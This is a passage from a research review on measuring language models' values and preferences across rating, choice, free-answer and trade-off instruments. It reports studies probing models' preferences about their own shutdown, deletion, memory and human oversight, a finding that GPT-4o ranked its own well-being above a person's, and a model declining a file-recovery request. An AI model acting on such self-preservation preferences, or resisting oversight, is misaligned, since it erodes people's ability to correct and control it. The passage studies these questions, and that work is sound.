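The simplest comparison is whether a model chose the response it had rated higher. The researchers scored a match as 1, a mismatch as 0 and a tie in the ratings as 0.5, so a model whose ratings were unrelated to its choices would average 0.5. They counted a link between ratings and choices as supported only if at least 80 per cent of the data in every bank were usable, the result was statistically significant, and the result didn't depend on a single bank.

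Ten configurations met this standard. Their scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.86, with a median of 0.73, so ratings predicted choices with a fair number of exceptions. Another seven gave enough usable answers for an estimate but too few to meet the standard. All seven also consistently favoured their higher-rated responses, in every bank and significantly so overall. The remaining 18 gave too few usable answers for any estimate. Fourteen of these were base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions.

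Comparing free answers with the other two formats is harder because the text first has to be translated into values. A program scored every ready-made response and every free answer for support of or opposition to each of Schwartz's ten values. This gave each configuration up to three value profiles. The median rank correlation was 0.73 between the rating and choice profiles, 0.43 between ratings and free answers, and 0.50 between choices and free answers.

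The first figure is higher partly because the rating and choice profiles both combine the program's scores for the same ready-made responses, so a scoring mistake affects both in the same way. A free answer is new text, with its own scoring mistakes. The drop from 0.73 to 0.43 could therefore mean that models weigh different considerations when they write, or that the scoring is noisy.

No configuration met the standard for one shared profile across formats. The program found no value in 46.9 per cent of the free answers, so no configuration had enough scorable text in all four banks. Chetvergov and colleagues therefore treat the question as unmeasured and do not conclude that the profiles are unrelated. The available estimates suggest a weak link. On a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match, ratings and choices were 0.44 to 0.87 more similar when they concerned the same situation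 than when situations were paired at random. For ratings and free answers, the difference was only 0.03 to 0.13.

The models also completed a 40-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire. The profiles from the questionnaire had a median correlation of 0.04 with those from the free answers. The comparison is not matched, since the questionnaire doesn't contain the same situations, but it compares a widely used kind of test with the kind of text that users read.

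### One situation, three answers

To illustrate the problem, the team describes how GLM-4.7-Flash, a small Chinese model, handled a situation with five prewritten responses. When the model rated each response separately, it gave its highest score, 4.5 out of 6, to focusing on personal growth and building a support network. When it compared the responses in pairs, it chose a different one in all eight comparisons, against each of the other four in both orders. When it answered in its own words, it recommended consulting a divorce attorney, making a plan and gathering resources to regain control.

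The model's overall profile shifted similarly between tasks. Its top two values were stimulation and benevolence in the ratings, self-direction and benevolence in the choices, and security and achievement in the free answers. Averaging the three profiles would produce one that matches none of the tasks.

The three answers don't contradict each other, though. Someone going through a divorce may need both friends and a lawyer, and a model can rate one response highly and still choose another. The example is also not a typical result. GLM-4.7-Flash gave usable answers to only about half of the choice prompts and was one of the seven configurations with too little usable data.

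A fourth task gave a more consistent result. Each model chose between its own earlier free answer and the ready-made responses. Scores ranged from −1 (always the ready-made response) to +1 (always its own), with 0 for choices that changed with the order. The median was 0.79, and all 17 configurations with enough data preferred their own answers. Chetvergov and colleagues interpret this as continuity in behaviour, but a general preference for fuller answers could produce the same result, because the free-answer prompt had asked for reasons while many ready-made responses only describe an action.

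### How the scorer changes the values found

The program that scores text for values is part of the instrument. Chetvergov and colleagues tested how much this program matters by scoring the same free answers in five ways with three programs. ValueLlama classifies statements that another model has extracted from the answer as supporting or opposing a value. DeBERTa detects only whether a value is present, and the researchers applied it to the extracted statements, to single sentences and to whole answers. FULCRA gives every value a positive or negative score.

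| Scorer | Answers with any value | Answers with several values | Three highest values | Two lowest values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueLlama, extracted statements | 53.1% | 26.4% | benevolence, security, conformity | universalism, power |
| DeBERTa, extracted statements | 96.3% | 0.3% | universalism, security, conformity | power, achievement |
| DeBERTa, sentences | 97.1% | 1.1% | security, conformity, benevolence | achievement, tradition |
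| DeBERTa, whole answers | 97.1% | 12.6% | security, conformity, benevolence | tradition, achievement |
| FULCRA | 97.1% | 95.7% | benevolence, security, self-direction | stimulation, tradition |

The first two rows use the same extracted statements, yet universalism (concern for all people and for nature) ranks ninth out of ten in one and first in the other. ValueLlama and the sentence-level DeBERTa gave the same leading value for only 31.3 per cent of individual answers. Giving DeBERTa whole answers instead of sentences changed the leading value in almost 18 per cent of them.

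Some of this disagreement is legitimate. If an answer mentions power in order to reject it, DeBERTa should detect power and ValueLlama should score it negatively. Other cases look like errors, such as answers about environmental responsibility in which DeBERTa detected universalism and ValueLlama detected nothing.

To check the scorers, three people labelled the values in 200 of the answers. The researchers calculated how often each scorer ranked a value that most labellers saw above one they didn't, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. FULCRA reached 0.89 on the 91 answers it had scores for, DeBERTa reached 0.78 with extracted statements, and ValueLlama reached only 0.59. This test is somewhat unfair to ValueLlama, whose task is to judge direction. But the profile correlations of 0.43 and 0.50 both depend on ValueLlama, and random scoring errors lower correlations, so the models may be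 more consistent across formats than those correlations indicate. Switching to FULCRA would not settle how consistent they are, because it found several values in nearly every answer and the gap between its top two was typically 0.00024.

Part of the difficulty is the task itself, because people also disagree about which values a text expresses. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), two people independently chose the main Schwartz value in each of 1,000 short Russian texts and agreed on 62.4 per cent. Agreement is better when the question is only whether a value is present. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.75 between two people on that question, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Its automatic scorer, which also judges whether a text supports the value, reached about 0.62 against human labels. Automatic scoring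 can therefore work reasonably well if researchers check it on their own kind of text.

Model judges also disagree about political answers. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues had three models judge about 22,900 free-text answers. Any two judges put an answer on the same side (against, neutral or in favour) only 61 to 72 per cent of the time. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), two judges differed by three or more points on 806 answers, 507 of which were about gun control. Testers should report agreement for each topic, because an overall rate can hide a topic on which the scores are close to useless.

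A comparison between groups can hold across scorers even when the absolute figures differ. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) used two models to look for Schwartz's ten values in the morals that people and models drew from stories. GPT-4o found none of the values in 35.9 per cent of the human-written morals, while Gemini 2.5 Flash found none in 4.8 per cent. Both were far less likely to find none in the model-written morals (2.6 and 0.1 per cent, respectively).

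Two automatic methods can also agree with each other more than either agrees with people. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) compared models' descriptions of themselves with ratings of their replies. For responsiveness, a broad quality that includes adapting to the user, the self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with AI judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with human ratings. With 25 models, the gap is only suggestive, but it is a reason to include human ratings when validating a questionnaire.

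### Five ways to ask about a preference

Hung avoided the need to interpret free text by using only instruments that produce a number. The 15 outcomes in the study concern a model's own situation, and include shutdown, losing memory between conversations, and human oversight. Eight models responded to them through five instruments:

- a forced choice between two described outcomes
- a points game with a numerical cost, in which the model tries to collect points but one option carries a cost, and the score is the level of cost at which the model stops taking the points
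- the same game with the cost described in words
- a direct question about the rate at which the model would trade one outcome for another
- a prediction of which of two outcomes the model would choose

Hung repeated every combination of model, instrument and outcome five times, for 11,400 scored elicitations. Because the instruments use different units, Hung rescaled each model's scores on each instrument to the same average and spread. This removes overall differences in how willingly models accept the outcomes, so the results concern only how each model ranks the outcomes relative to one another.

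The analysis also needed a complete set of scores, which three models didn't provide. Hung therefore calculated the following variances from the other five: GPT, Gemini, GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek.

| Source of variance | What it reflects | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | a ranking shared by models and instruments | 0.1883 | 17.9% |
| Instrument by outcome | changes of ranking that an instrument causes in all models | 0.3124 | 29.7% |
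| Model by outcome | a model's own ranking, stable across instruments | 0.0279 | 2.7% |
| Model by instrument by outcome | a model's own ranking, specific to one instrument | 0.1963 | 18.6% |
| Residual | differences between repeats | 0.3279 | 31.1% |

Leaving the residual aside, two of these rows describe how models' rankings differ from one another. The instrument-specific part makes up 87.6 per cent of the two combined (0.1963/(0.1963 + 0.0279)). Most of the apparent difference between models' preferences therefore changes with the instrument.

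Even if the instruments made no difference, this share would be above zero, because small samples produce some apparent disagreement by chance. Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which one fixed ranking determined each model's answers on all five instruments. The simulated share averaged 27.8 per cent and never exceeded 44.2 per cent. The observed share is well above that range, and it stayed between 77.7 and 93.4 per cent when Hung left out any one instrument, any one model, or four outcomes that didn't suit the verbal version of the game.

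Similar instruments produced similar rankings. Averaged over all eight models, the forced choice and the predicted choice correlated at 0.99, and the two points games at 0.86. But the forced choice correlated at 0.01 with the numerical game and at −0.29 with the verbal one. The negative figure may be a mistake, since Hung had to write the favourable wording for the verbal game and couldn't rule out having scored it backwards. The 0.01 figure doesn't have this problem. A researcher who used only the forced choice and the predicted choice would have concluded that the preferences were almost perfectly stable.

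### From one instrument to 38

The variances also show how dependable a model's own ranking is, using the formula for the generalisability coefficient with instruments in place of wordings and situations. With five instruments and five repeats, the coefficient is:

0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.348

For a study with one instrument, the model-by-instrument-by-outcome part no longer shrinks:

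0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963 + 0.3279/5) = 0.096

A single instrument would therefore give a coefficient of roughly 0.10, or 0.05 without repeats. Even unlimited repeats would raise it only to 0.12. The table gives Hung's projections for larger studies.

| Instruments | 1 repeat | 5 repeats | 10 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
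| 20 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 40 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

Reaching 0.80, a common standard for decisions about an individual case, would take about 38 instruments with five repeats each. Hung counts only four families of instrument in the published studies of AI preferences.

The exact number of instruments in Hung's projection is very uncertain because it rests on only five models and five instruments. Kishore warns that variances estimated from a handful of models or prompts are very imprecise. In Kishore's simulated data, the 95 per cent interval for a variance estimated from three models ran from 0.02 to 4.14. If the instrument-specific share in Hung's projection were 77.7 per cent instead of 87.6, and the residual stayed the same size relative to the stable part, about 23 instruments would be enough. At 93.4 per cent, it would take 66. All of these figures support adding different instruments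 before adding repeats.

A deeper problem is that the formula treats the instruments as interchangeable measures of one thing. Kishore notes that deciding which versions of a prompt are equivalent is a substantive judgement, and that a version that changes the construct is a different instrument. Choosing between two outcomes shows which one a model ranks higher, while the points game shows what it will sacrifice for a reward unrelated to the outcome. If these are different constructs, averaging 38 such instruments would give a reliable score for a mixture that is hard to interpret.

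The missing models narrow the result further. Claude refused 18.4 per cent of the prompts and answered exactly zero to every scored question about exchange rates, which left no ranking to analyse. Hermes, a model built on Llama, hit the length limit in 32.4 per cent of its responses, and Llama itself had gaps in its scores too. The balanced analysis therefore describes models that readily answer questions of this kind. All the prompts were in one language and single-turn, so the study can't show whether a preference would be more stable over a longer conversation.

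### Whether there is still something to measure

A low coefficient doesn't show that the models have no preferences, because it depends on differences between models, and these five were much alike. Averaged over the instruments, their rankings correlated at between 0.62 and 0.95. A test can't easily distinguish models this similar, even if the ranking they share is stable.

The first row of Hung's variance table suggests such a shared ranking exists. Applying the same formula to that row, with the five models averaged, gives a coefficient of about 0.71 for five instruments and 0.34 for one. These figures are probably too high, because two pairs of instruments were near duplicates. Even so, Hung's data support claims about what these models have in common better than claims about how one differs from the others.

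Some individual outcomes also had high coefficients. For human oversight, the coefficient for differences between the models was 0.894 with five instruments and, given the same variances, would be about 0.63 with one. The next highest were criticism (0.769) and the properties of a successor model (0.746). For four outcomes, including weight deletion and memory across conversations, the coefficient was zero. Luck probably contributed to the highest of these 15 results, which come from five models, but the spread shows that an average can hide both usable and unusable measurements.

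Research on people gives more general support to this reply. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data from 579,114 respondents on 358 measures of willingness to take risks. The measures were of three kinds: questions about attitudes to risk, questions about how often people do risky things, and tasks such as choosing between lotteries. The average correlation between measures was only 0.17, and between measures of different kinds it was about 0.1 or less. Yet both kinds of self-report had a reliability of about 0.6, compared with 0.25 for the tasks.

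The reliability of the measures explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how well they agreed, so random error was not the main reason for the disagreement. Bagaïni and colleagues suggest that the measures may capture different aspects of risk. For example, how often someone drives dangerously depends partly on whether they own a car.

Combining such measures can still reveal a stable factor. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* and *Structural projections to the nucleus accumbens link to impulsive components* both use a general factor from an earlier analysis of 39 risk measures. This factor accounted for 61 per cent of the variance that the statistical model explained, and seven narrower factors accounted for the rest. When people repeated the measures six months later, the general factor's reliability was 0.85, higher than that of any behavioural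 task.

Language models may have stable tendencies that particular instruments miss. Contreras found that people and AI judges agreed moderately about how the 25 models behave, with an average correlation of 0.51 across five qualities. The models' self-descriptions correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09. The models evidently behaved differently from one another in ways that observers could recognise but the questionnaire barely detected.

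Different instruments can also give similar results when a model has a clear role. In *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026), GPT-5.4 played 50 characters in 500 scenarios, first choosing one of three ways to handle the character's emotions and then rating all three. In both formats, more conscientious characters were less inclined to express what they really felt.

Instruments can also agree because a model habitually gives flattering answers, so agreement doesn't prove that it holds a value. The main dimension that Plisiecki and colleagues found across questionnaires had an absolute correlation of 0.91 with a score for socially desirable answering. The 39 human risk measures offer some protection against this because they include tasks as well as self-reports. Hung planned a task in which one option would carry a penalty or a reward, but didn't build it, so all five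 instruments that produced scores rely on a model's replies to described situations.

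## Large sets of trade-off questions

Three forced choices can reveal a contradiction in a model's preferences that a single choice can't. If the model prefers a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot and a parrot to a kayak, no ranking of the three fits its answers. With thousands of choices, a tester can measure how often such cycles occur and check whether one ranking predicts answers to new questions. This is the best argument for studying values with short prompts, because the evidence comes from the pattern of answers rather than any single answer.

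### Fitting a ranking to the choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made this argument with 500 short descriptions of possible events. Some were gifts, such as a kayak. Others concerned politics, the legal rights of AI systems, or an asteroid that devastates the Earth. The researchers showed the model two events, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", and required it to reply "A" or "B". They repeated each question, with the events in both orders. Because 500 events form 124,750 pairs, a program chose which pairs to ask about, favouring events that seemed close in value and that it had rarely compared.

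They then fitted a *Thurstonian model*, which gives each event a utility, a number for how strongly the language model favours it. The utility varies from one answer to the next around an average μ, with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability, so Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is about 0.84. Suppose the kayak has an average utility of 1, the horse 0 and the parrot −1, each with a variance of 0.5. The model should then choose the kayak over the horse in 84 per cent of runs, and the horse over the parrot equally often. The formula also predicts, without any data on that pair, that the model will choose the kayak over the parrot in 98 per cent of runs, so asking about the pair tests the whole ranking.

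### Coherence in larger models

Mazeika and colleagues measured coherence in three main ways:

- decisiveness: how strongly the model favours one event in a pair, whichever order they appear in
- cycles: how often three randomly chosen events form a contradiction like the one above
- fit: how often the utilities predict the preferred event in pairs left out of the fitting

All three improved as models scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In the largest models, less than 1 per cent of triples were cycles. Random answers would produce cycles in 25 per cent of triples, because two of the eight possible answer patterns for three pairs are cycles. The utilities also partly predicted free answers. When asked questions such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

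To check robustness, Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the question, changed the option labels and placed the questions after long software-engineering records. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini remained strongly correlated under all these changes. This is better evidence of stability than most value tests offer, but the correlations cover events as different as an asteroid disaster and a free kayak. A model that always ranks disasters last will produce a high correlation even if its answers to questions with closer options, such as whether the United States should tax carbon, change with the wording.

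*How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) reduces this problem by studying a single subject. Autenrieth had 23 experts rate 48 principles for AI in teaching, such as tolerating errors and attending to students' emotional well-being, and turned each principle into three scenarios, one that followed it, one that was neutral and one that contradicted it. GPT-5.1 then compared all 10,296 pairs of scenarios ten times each. Only 0.22 per cent of the sampled triples were cycles.

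GPT-5.1 mostly agreed with the experts where they agreed with one another, but differed from them where they were divided. For example, it favoured AI that responds to students' emotions, while the experts failed to agree on any of the four principles about emotional and aesthetic experience. When Autenrieth later asked some of them about emotional support, only 5.9 per cent wanted the AI to provide it directly. The rest split evenly between having the AI refer students to a person and combining the two approaches. No single question could have revealed where the model and the experts disagree. The near-perfect consistency is less impressive because a third of the scenarios contradicted principles that experts had proposed, so many pairs probably had an easy answer.

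### Exchange rates between lives

The most widely discussed result in *Utility Engineering* concerns quantities. Mazeika and colleagues described different numbers of people in different countries whose lives are saved, estimated a utility for each description, and fitted a curve for each country X:

U(N lives in X) = a × ln(N) + b

With a logarithmic curve, each doubling of the number of lives adds the same utility. The exchange rate between two countries is the ratio of lives at which their utilities are equal. If both curves have the same slope a, the rate is exp((b₁ − b₂)/a). By this method, one life in Japan had about the same utility for GPT-4o as ten in the United States. Lives in Pakistan ranked above those in China, which ranked above those in the United States. In a similar comparison of well-being, GPT-4o's own ranked above that of a middle-class American.

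The ratio is easy to misread because it depends on both the slope and the gap between countries. The following invented models all have an exchange rate of ten to one, assuming the two variances in the Thurstonian formula add to 1.

| Slope (a) | Gap (b₁ − b₂) | Choices of the favoured country at equal numbers | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.30 | 99% | 10 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 87% | 10 to 1 |
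| 0.1 | 0.23 | 59% | 10 to 1 |

The model in the first row has a strong national bias. The model in the last row barely favours either country, but its choices also barely depend on how many people are saved. Readers can't see this difference if they are told only that both models would "trade ten lives for one".

The question also describes the options as observations about the world, and saying that people in one country are saved doesn't imply that anyone in the other country dies. A model could treat the options as two pieces of good news and pick the more welcome or surprising one. Its answer would then be weak evidence about whom it would save if it could save only one group.

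### The same countries with a neutral option

Khan and colleagues suspected that the ranking of countries came from the lack of a neutral answer. They had GPT-4o compare lives in 11 countries, testing all 55 pairs in both directions, three times each. On a four-point scale that required a preference, the countries received unequal scores, as in the original study. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, GPT-4o chose the middle in every comparison, so each country scored exactly 0.50.

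Khan and colleagues averaged ratings, while Mazeika and colleagues derived exchange rates from fitted curves, so this is not an exact replication. That difference can't explain the main result, though, because Khan and colleagues scored both of their scales the same way and only one produced a ranking.

*Utility Engineering* contains a possible reply. Mazeika and colleagues wrote that GPT-4o may deny favouring any country when asked outright, but that its choices reveal a preference it doesn't state. On this view, the neutral option, like a direct question, lets the model give the answer it was trained to give. They also argue that a model is expressing indifference when it picks the same letter in both orders, and that averaging the two orders records this as an even split. In their tests, averaging made the utilities fit much better for a wide range of models.

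That improvement suggests that models fall back on a favourite letter mainly when they rank two events close together. A simple bias towards a letter would also have most influence where little else affects the choice, so the improvement doesn't establish Mazeika and colleagues' conclusion that the letter is a learned way of expressing indifference. But GPT-4o's forced choices between countries weren't just an order effect, which would have cancelled out, so something about the country names affected the answers. To tell whether this is a value or a faint association that appears only under pressure, we would need to know whether it influences decisions in which neutrality is possible, and neither experiment tested any.

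Repeating the original method can't settle this. *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, by the pseudonymous blogger Arctotherium, applied a similar method to newer models and found only one, Grok 4 Fast, to be roughly egalitarian across race and sex. This suggests that uneven exchange rates are not peculiar to GPT-4o, but the result is open to the same objection about the format.

### Raising the stakes step by step

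A stricter test of coherence varies the stakes. A model that would give up points in a game to avoid a mild penalty should also give them up to avoid a severe one.

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, told eight models to maximise their points by choosing 1, 2 or 3, with each number worth that many points. In five versions, choosing 3 also brought a penalty, such as reduced computing power, more human oversight, shutdown or deletion, with a severity from 0 to 10. In the sixth, choosing 2 earned the model free time. They ran each version 50 times at every level. Of the 48 combinations of model and consequence, one showed a smooth trade-off, four a sharp threshold, 17 a weak trade-off and 26 none. They call the first two groups, 10.4 per cent of the total, coherent.

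That figure probably understates how orderly the models were. A model that took three points at every level counted as having no trade-off, although it was following the prompt exactly. Claude Opus 4.1, for instance, never changed its choice as the restrictions on its capabilities grew more severe. This may reflect a preference for the stated goal alone, which is a coherent preference. The top two categories also required the share of a given choice to move in only one direction. With 50 runs per level, chance alone can cause a small reversal. GPT-4o's choices changed by 90 percentage points as the restrictions increased, but Mikaelson and colleagues labelled this trade-off weak because the change was uneven.

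*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) is a closer test of Mazeika and colleagues' findings because it starts from the same list of events. Ajayi and colleagues argue that finding a utility function for a fixed set of choices is too easy, and that coherent values should also predict how a model chooses when an option improves. A model that prefers A to B should normally also prefer a better version of A to B.

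For each suitable event, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions, which formed a seven-step ladder with the original. A ladder about religious freedom might start with a government that tolerates private worship and end with one that protects every form of public worship. After people had revised the ladders and GPT-5.5 had checked their order, 100 remained. The researchers asked each model to choose between every step and each of 30 unrelated events, 20 times per pair, which took about 420,000 prompts per model. This produced 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose each step of one ladder over one unrelated event. A curve passed if it never fell from one step to the next.

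On average, 59.5 per cent of curves passed. The models chose the higher of two steps 97.3 per cent of the time when they compared them directly, but were inconsistent when they compared each step with something else.

The 40 per cent failure rate overstates how disordered the models' choices were, because a single backward step, even a drop from 50 to 45 per cent, fails the whole curve. If about one step in twelve went backwards, independently of the others, only about 60 per cent of seven-step curves would pass. A simple statistical model also predicted held-out answers much better from the real steps than from shuffled ones. Ajayi and colleagues therefore found that the choices generally rose along the ladders, but the order of the steps was not dependable.

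### Whether size or reasoning makes models coherent

Their results don't show the rise with scale that Mazeika and colleagues reported. GPT-5.4 Mini passed more often than the larger GPT-5.4, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did about as well as GPT-5.4 with reasoning. The comparison is imperfect because developers often train small models on the outputs of large ones, so a small model may inherit some of a larger model's coherence.

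Letting models reason before answering made a bigger difference, at least in the GPT-5.4 family. The table compares the six models tested both with and without reasoning. The last two columns show how many curves had a statistically clear trend from the lowest step to the highest.

| Model | Never falls, no reasoning | Never falls, reasoning | Clear trend, no reasoning | Clear trend, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
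| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |

Reasoning raised the pass rate in five of the six models, but it reduced the share of curves with a clear trend in all six. Both can happen because a flat curve also passes. A model that always chose the fixed event, however good the alternative became, would pass because its curve would never go backwards. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate and unusually flat curves. Some of the benefit of reasoning may therefore come from firmer choices that respond less to the stakes, rather than from a better ordering of values.

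Results also varied by subject. Without reasoning, models passed the test on 68 per cent of curves about life and species, but only 40 per cent of those about religion and 38 per cent of those about personal freedom. For the models tested with reasoning, the figures were 89, 43 and 39 per cent. Reasoning seems to have helped least on the subjects where people disagree most, so a high average for coherence is weak evidence that a model is consistent on contested questions.

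### One ranking or several

Inconsistent choices may also come from a model switching between rankings that are each consistent. Suppose it ranks three options in the order A, B, C in a third of its runs, B, C, A in another third, and C, A, B in the rest. It then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A in two thirds of runs each, so its combined choices form a cycle.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) presents a statistical method for finding such mixtures of rankings in repeated comparisons. Across seven models and four tasks, several rankings often explained the inconsistencies better than one ranking with random noise. In dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, models that disagreed overall could still share some of the underlying rankings. An average over all of a model's answers can therefore describe a compromise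 that the model never expresses, and detecting this requires a large set of repeated questions. This matters for a developer who wants different users to see different reasonable views.

### Ranking values through dilemmas

The studies described so far rank events, and a reader has to work out which values the ranking reflects. In dilemma sets, the designers label each option beforehand with the values it serves. DailyDilemmas, which Chiu and colleagues released in 2024, contains conflicts from everyday life, while AIRiskDilemmas, from 2025, concentrates on values relevant to AI safety. If a model reports a friend's mistake instead of covering it up, the choice might count as a win for honesty over loyalty. Combining many such wins and losses produces a ranking of values.

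Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stress testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, also tested trade-offs between values but let models answer freely. They wrote chat requests that each set two values against each other, using 3,302 value labels derived from real conversations with Claude. Another model then scored how strongly each reply expressed the two values.

In 2026, a researcher named Tim posted an interim analysis of 43,960 of these questions on the Alignment Forum. It ranked the values with a *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each value a strength θ:

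P(value 1 beats value 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ₁ − θ₂)))

GPT-4.1 mini had a strength of 1.71 for "dramatic craft" and −0.02 for "narrative restraint", which implies that drama should win over restraint about 85 per cent of the time. Grok 4's strengths were 3.69 and −3.41, which implies more than 99 per cent. The analysis also corrected for questions whose phrasing favoured one of the values.

To test the rankings, Tim repeatedly fitted them to 90 per cent of the questions and predicted the winners in the rest. Guessing would be right half the time. The rankings were right 88.1 per cent of the time for Grok 4 and 85.6 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 63.9 per cent for GPT-4o and 62.4 per cent for o4-mini. A ranking of values is therefore a useful summary of some models' replies but only slightly better than chance for others. Some of the accuracy may come from easy comparisons, since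 the labels include "manipulation" and "moral disregard", which most models will rarely express.

A second test used Petri, an Anthropic tool in which one AI model questions another over several turns. For the four models tested, the rankings predicted the winning value more often than chance, and they were more accurate when the difference in strength was large. The test had only 20 pairs of values, chosen because the rankings predicted clear differences. It therefore shows that strong preferences can carry over to longer conversations, but not how often weaker ones do.

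A third test found almost no effect. Tim took requests that models sometimes refuse and rewrote them to appeal to values the model ranked highly. For example, Grok 4 ranked academic excellence highly, so one rewritten request mentioned a calculus exam. Models should have refused these versions less often if the rankings governed refusals, but overall they didn't. The one exception, for Grok 4 on one set of questions, could be due to chance. Mentioning an exam is a superficial way to appeal to academic excellence, so the result doesn't prove that the values are irrelevant to refusals, but it doesn't support using such rankings to predict safety behaviour.

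### What more questions can fix

A larger set reduces random error, and fitting a ranking lets answers about one pair improve the estimates for others. A larger set also broadens coverage, but even a huge one can have little data on each value. In the data Tim analysed, each value appears in about 27 questions on average, and the questions cover fewer than 1 per cent of the 5.4 million possible pairs of values. For this reason, Tim limited some comparisons to values with more than about 30 contests. Merging similar labels would give more data per value, but it would treat "legal justice" and other kinds of justice as the same thing.

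Adding more questions doesn't remove a distortion that every question shares, and tests of coherence can miss it completely. If a model always picked the option with more words, its choices would contain no cycles apart from ties, and a utility function would fit them almost perfectly, but they would reveal nothing about its values. Real models are not this simple, but *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also separates models' coherence about the economic content of a choice from their sensitivity to irrelevant features of the question. The models it tested did well on basic measures of coherence. Mazeika and colleagues varied the wording and labels, which rules out some distortions of this kind, but every variation kept the forced choice between two options.

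Free answers avoid that restriction, but options can still be omitted because the scoring can be limited to two values. In one of Zhang and colleagues' questions, meant to set "legal justice" against "experience sharing", a supposed volunteer on a child-abuse case asked how to recover deleted files. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to give technical guidance because such work requires legal authority, and scored 2 out of 6 for legal justice and 0 for experience sharing. This counts as a win for legal justice in the ranking, although the model refused to help the investigation and its stated reason was about who should do the work.

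Rankings also depend on the conflicts the designers invent. If a set mostly pits honesty against saving lives, honesty will lose often. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for strong opponents, but it assumes that a value's strength is the same in every context, so it can't represent a language model that is strict about honesty in medicine and relaxed about it in fiction. Adding more dilemmas from the same generator would make the average more precise, but it wouldn't bring the set's mix of medicine and fiction closer to what users ask about.

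## Stated values compared with conduct in different settings

The rankings from trade-off tests mostly describe what a model picks when its answer has no consequences. A tester who wants to predict behaviour also needs to know how well a model's *stated values* (what it says it values) match its *enacted values* (what its choices or actions favour). The two often differ in people, which psychologists call the value–action gap. For example, someone can sincerely value health but rarely exercise.

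Researchers who look for a gap between a model's stated values and its actions use "action" to mean very different things. In some studies the model picks a described action from a list, in others it gives advice, and in a few it carries out a task.

### Picking an action from a list

In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) combined 12 countries, 11 topics and 56 values from Schwartz's theory into 7,392 cases, such as social power at work in India. Seven models first stated whether they agreed with each value in its setting, then, in a separate task, chose between two first-person descriptions of actions, one expressing the value and one rejecting it. The researchers averaged each answer over eight prompts. In one mismatch, a model disagreed with social power at work but chose the description of making the team's decisions and enforcing its deadlines.

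They measured the match with an *F1 score*, treating disagreement as the category to detect:

F1 = 2 × disagrees in both tasks / (2 × disagrees in both tasks + mismatches)

The average scores ranged from 0.18 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini, and Shen and colleagues conclude that the models' stated values align poorly with their actions. These scores exaggerate the gap because the formula ignores every case in which a model agreed in both tasks, and 70 to 80 per cent of the answers were "agree". Random answers would score only about 0.3. The models' answers in the two tasks differed in 14 to 19 per cent of cases, compared with the 37.5 per cent expected if a model agreed 75 per cent of the time in each task and the two tasks were unrelated.

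The direction of the mismatches also varied between models. In 1,385 of its 1,421 mismatches, GPT-3.5 Turbo rejected a value but chose the action that expressed it. Claude Sonnet 4 mostly did the opposite. Some mismatches may come from how the actions were worded. In one case, a model endorsed loyalty in a religious group but chose to criticise members it disagreed with instead of showing them "unwavering support" every time, as many loyal people would. Shen and colleagues' study had no human participants, so it can't show whether people would have been more consistent.

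*Knowing But Not Doing* compares how highly each of Schwartz's ten values scored on a questionnaire with how often respondents chose it in scenarios. The researchers took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 write actions that expressed each value. This produced 15,000 questions with four options each. Ten models and 55 Americans, 47 of whom passed the attention checks, answered scenario questions and the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire.

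| Comparison of value profiles | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Models' questionnaire and models' scenarios | 0.32 |
| People's questionnaire and people's scenarios | 0.41 |
| Models and people, questionnaire | 0.91 |
| Models and people, scenarios | 0.99 |

The correlations in the first two rows suggest that the gap is about as wide in people as in models. They are rough estimates because each is based on only ten values, and the 95 per cent interval around 0.32 runs from about −0.39 to 0.79. Testing ten models helps little because their scenario profiles were nearly identical, and every pair correlated at 0.99 or higher.

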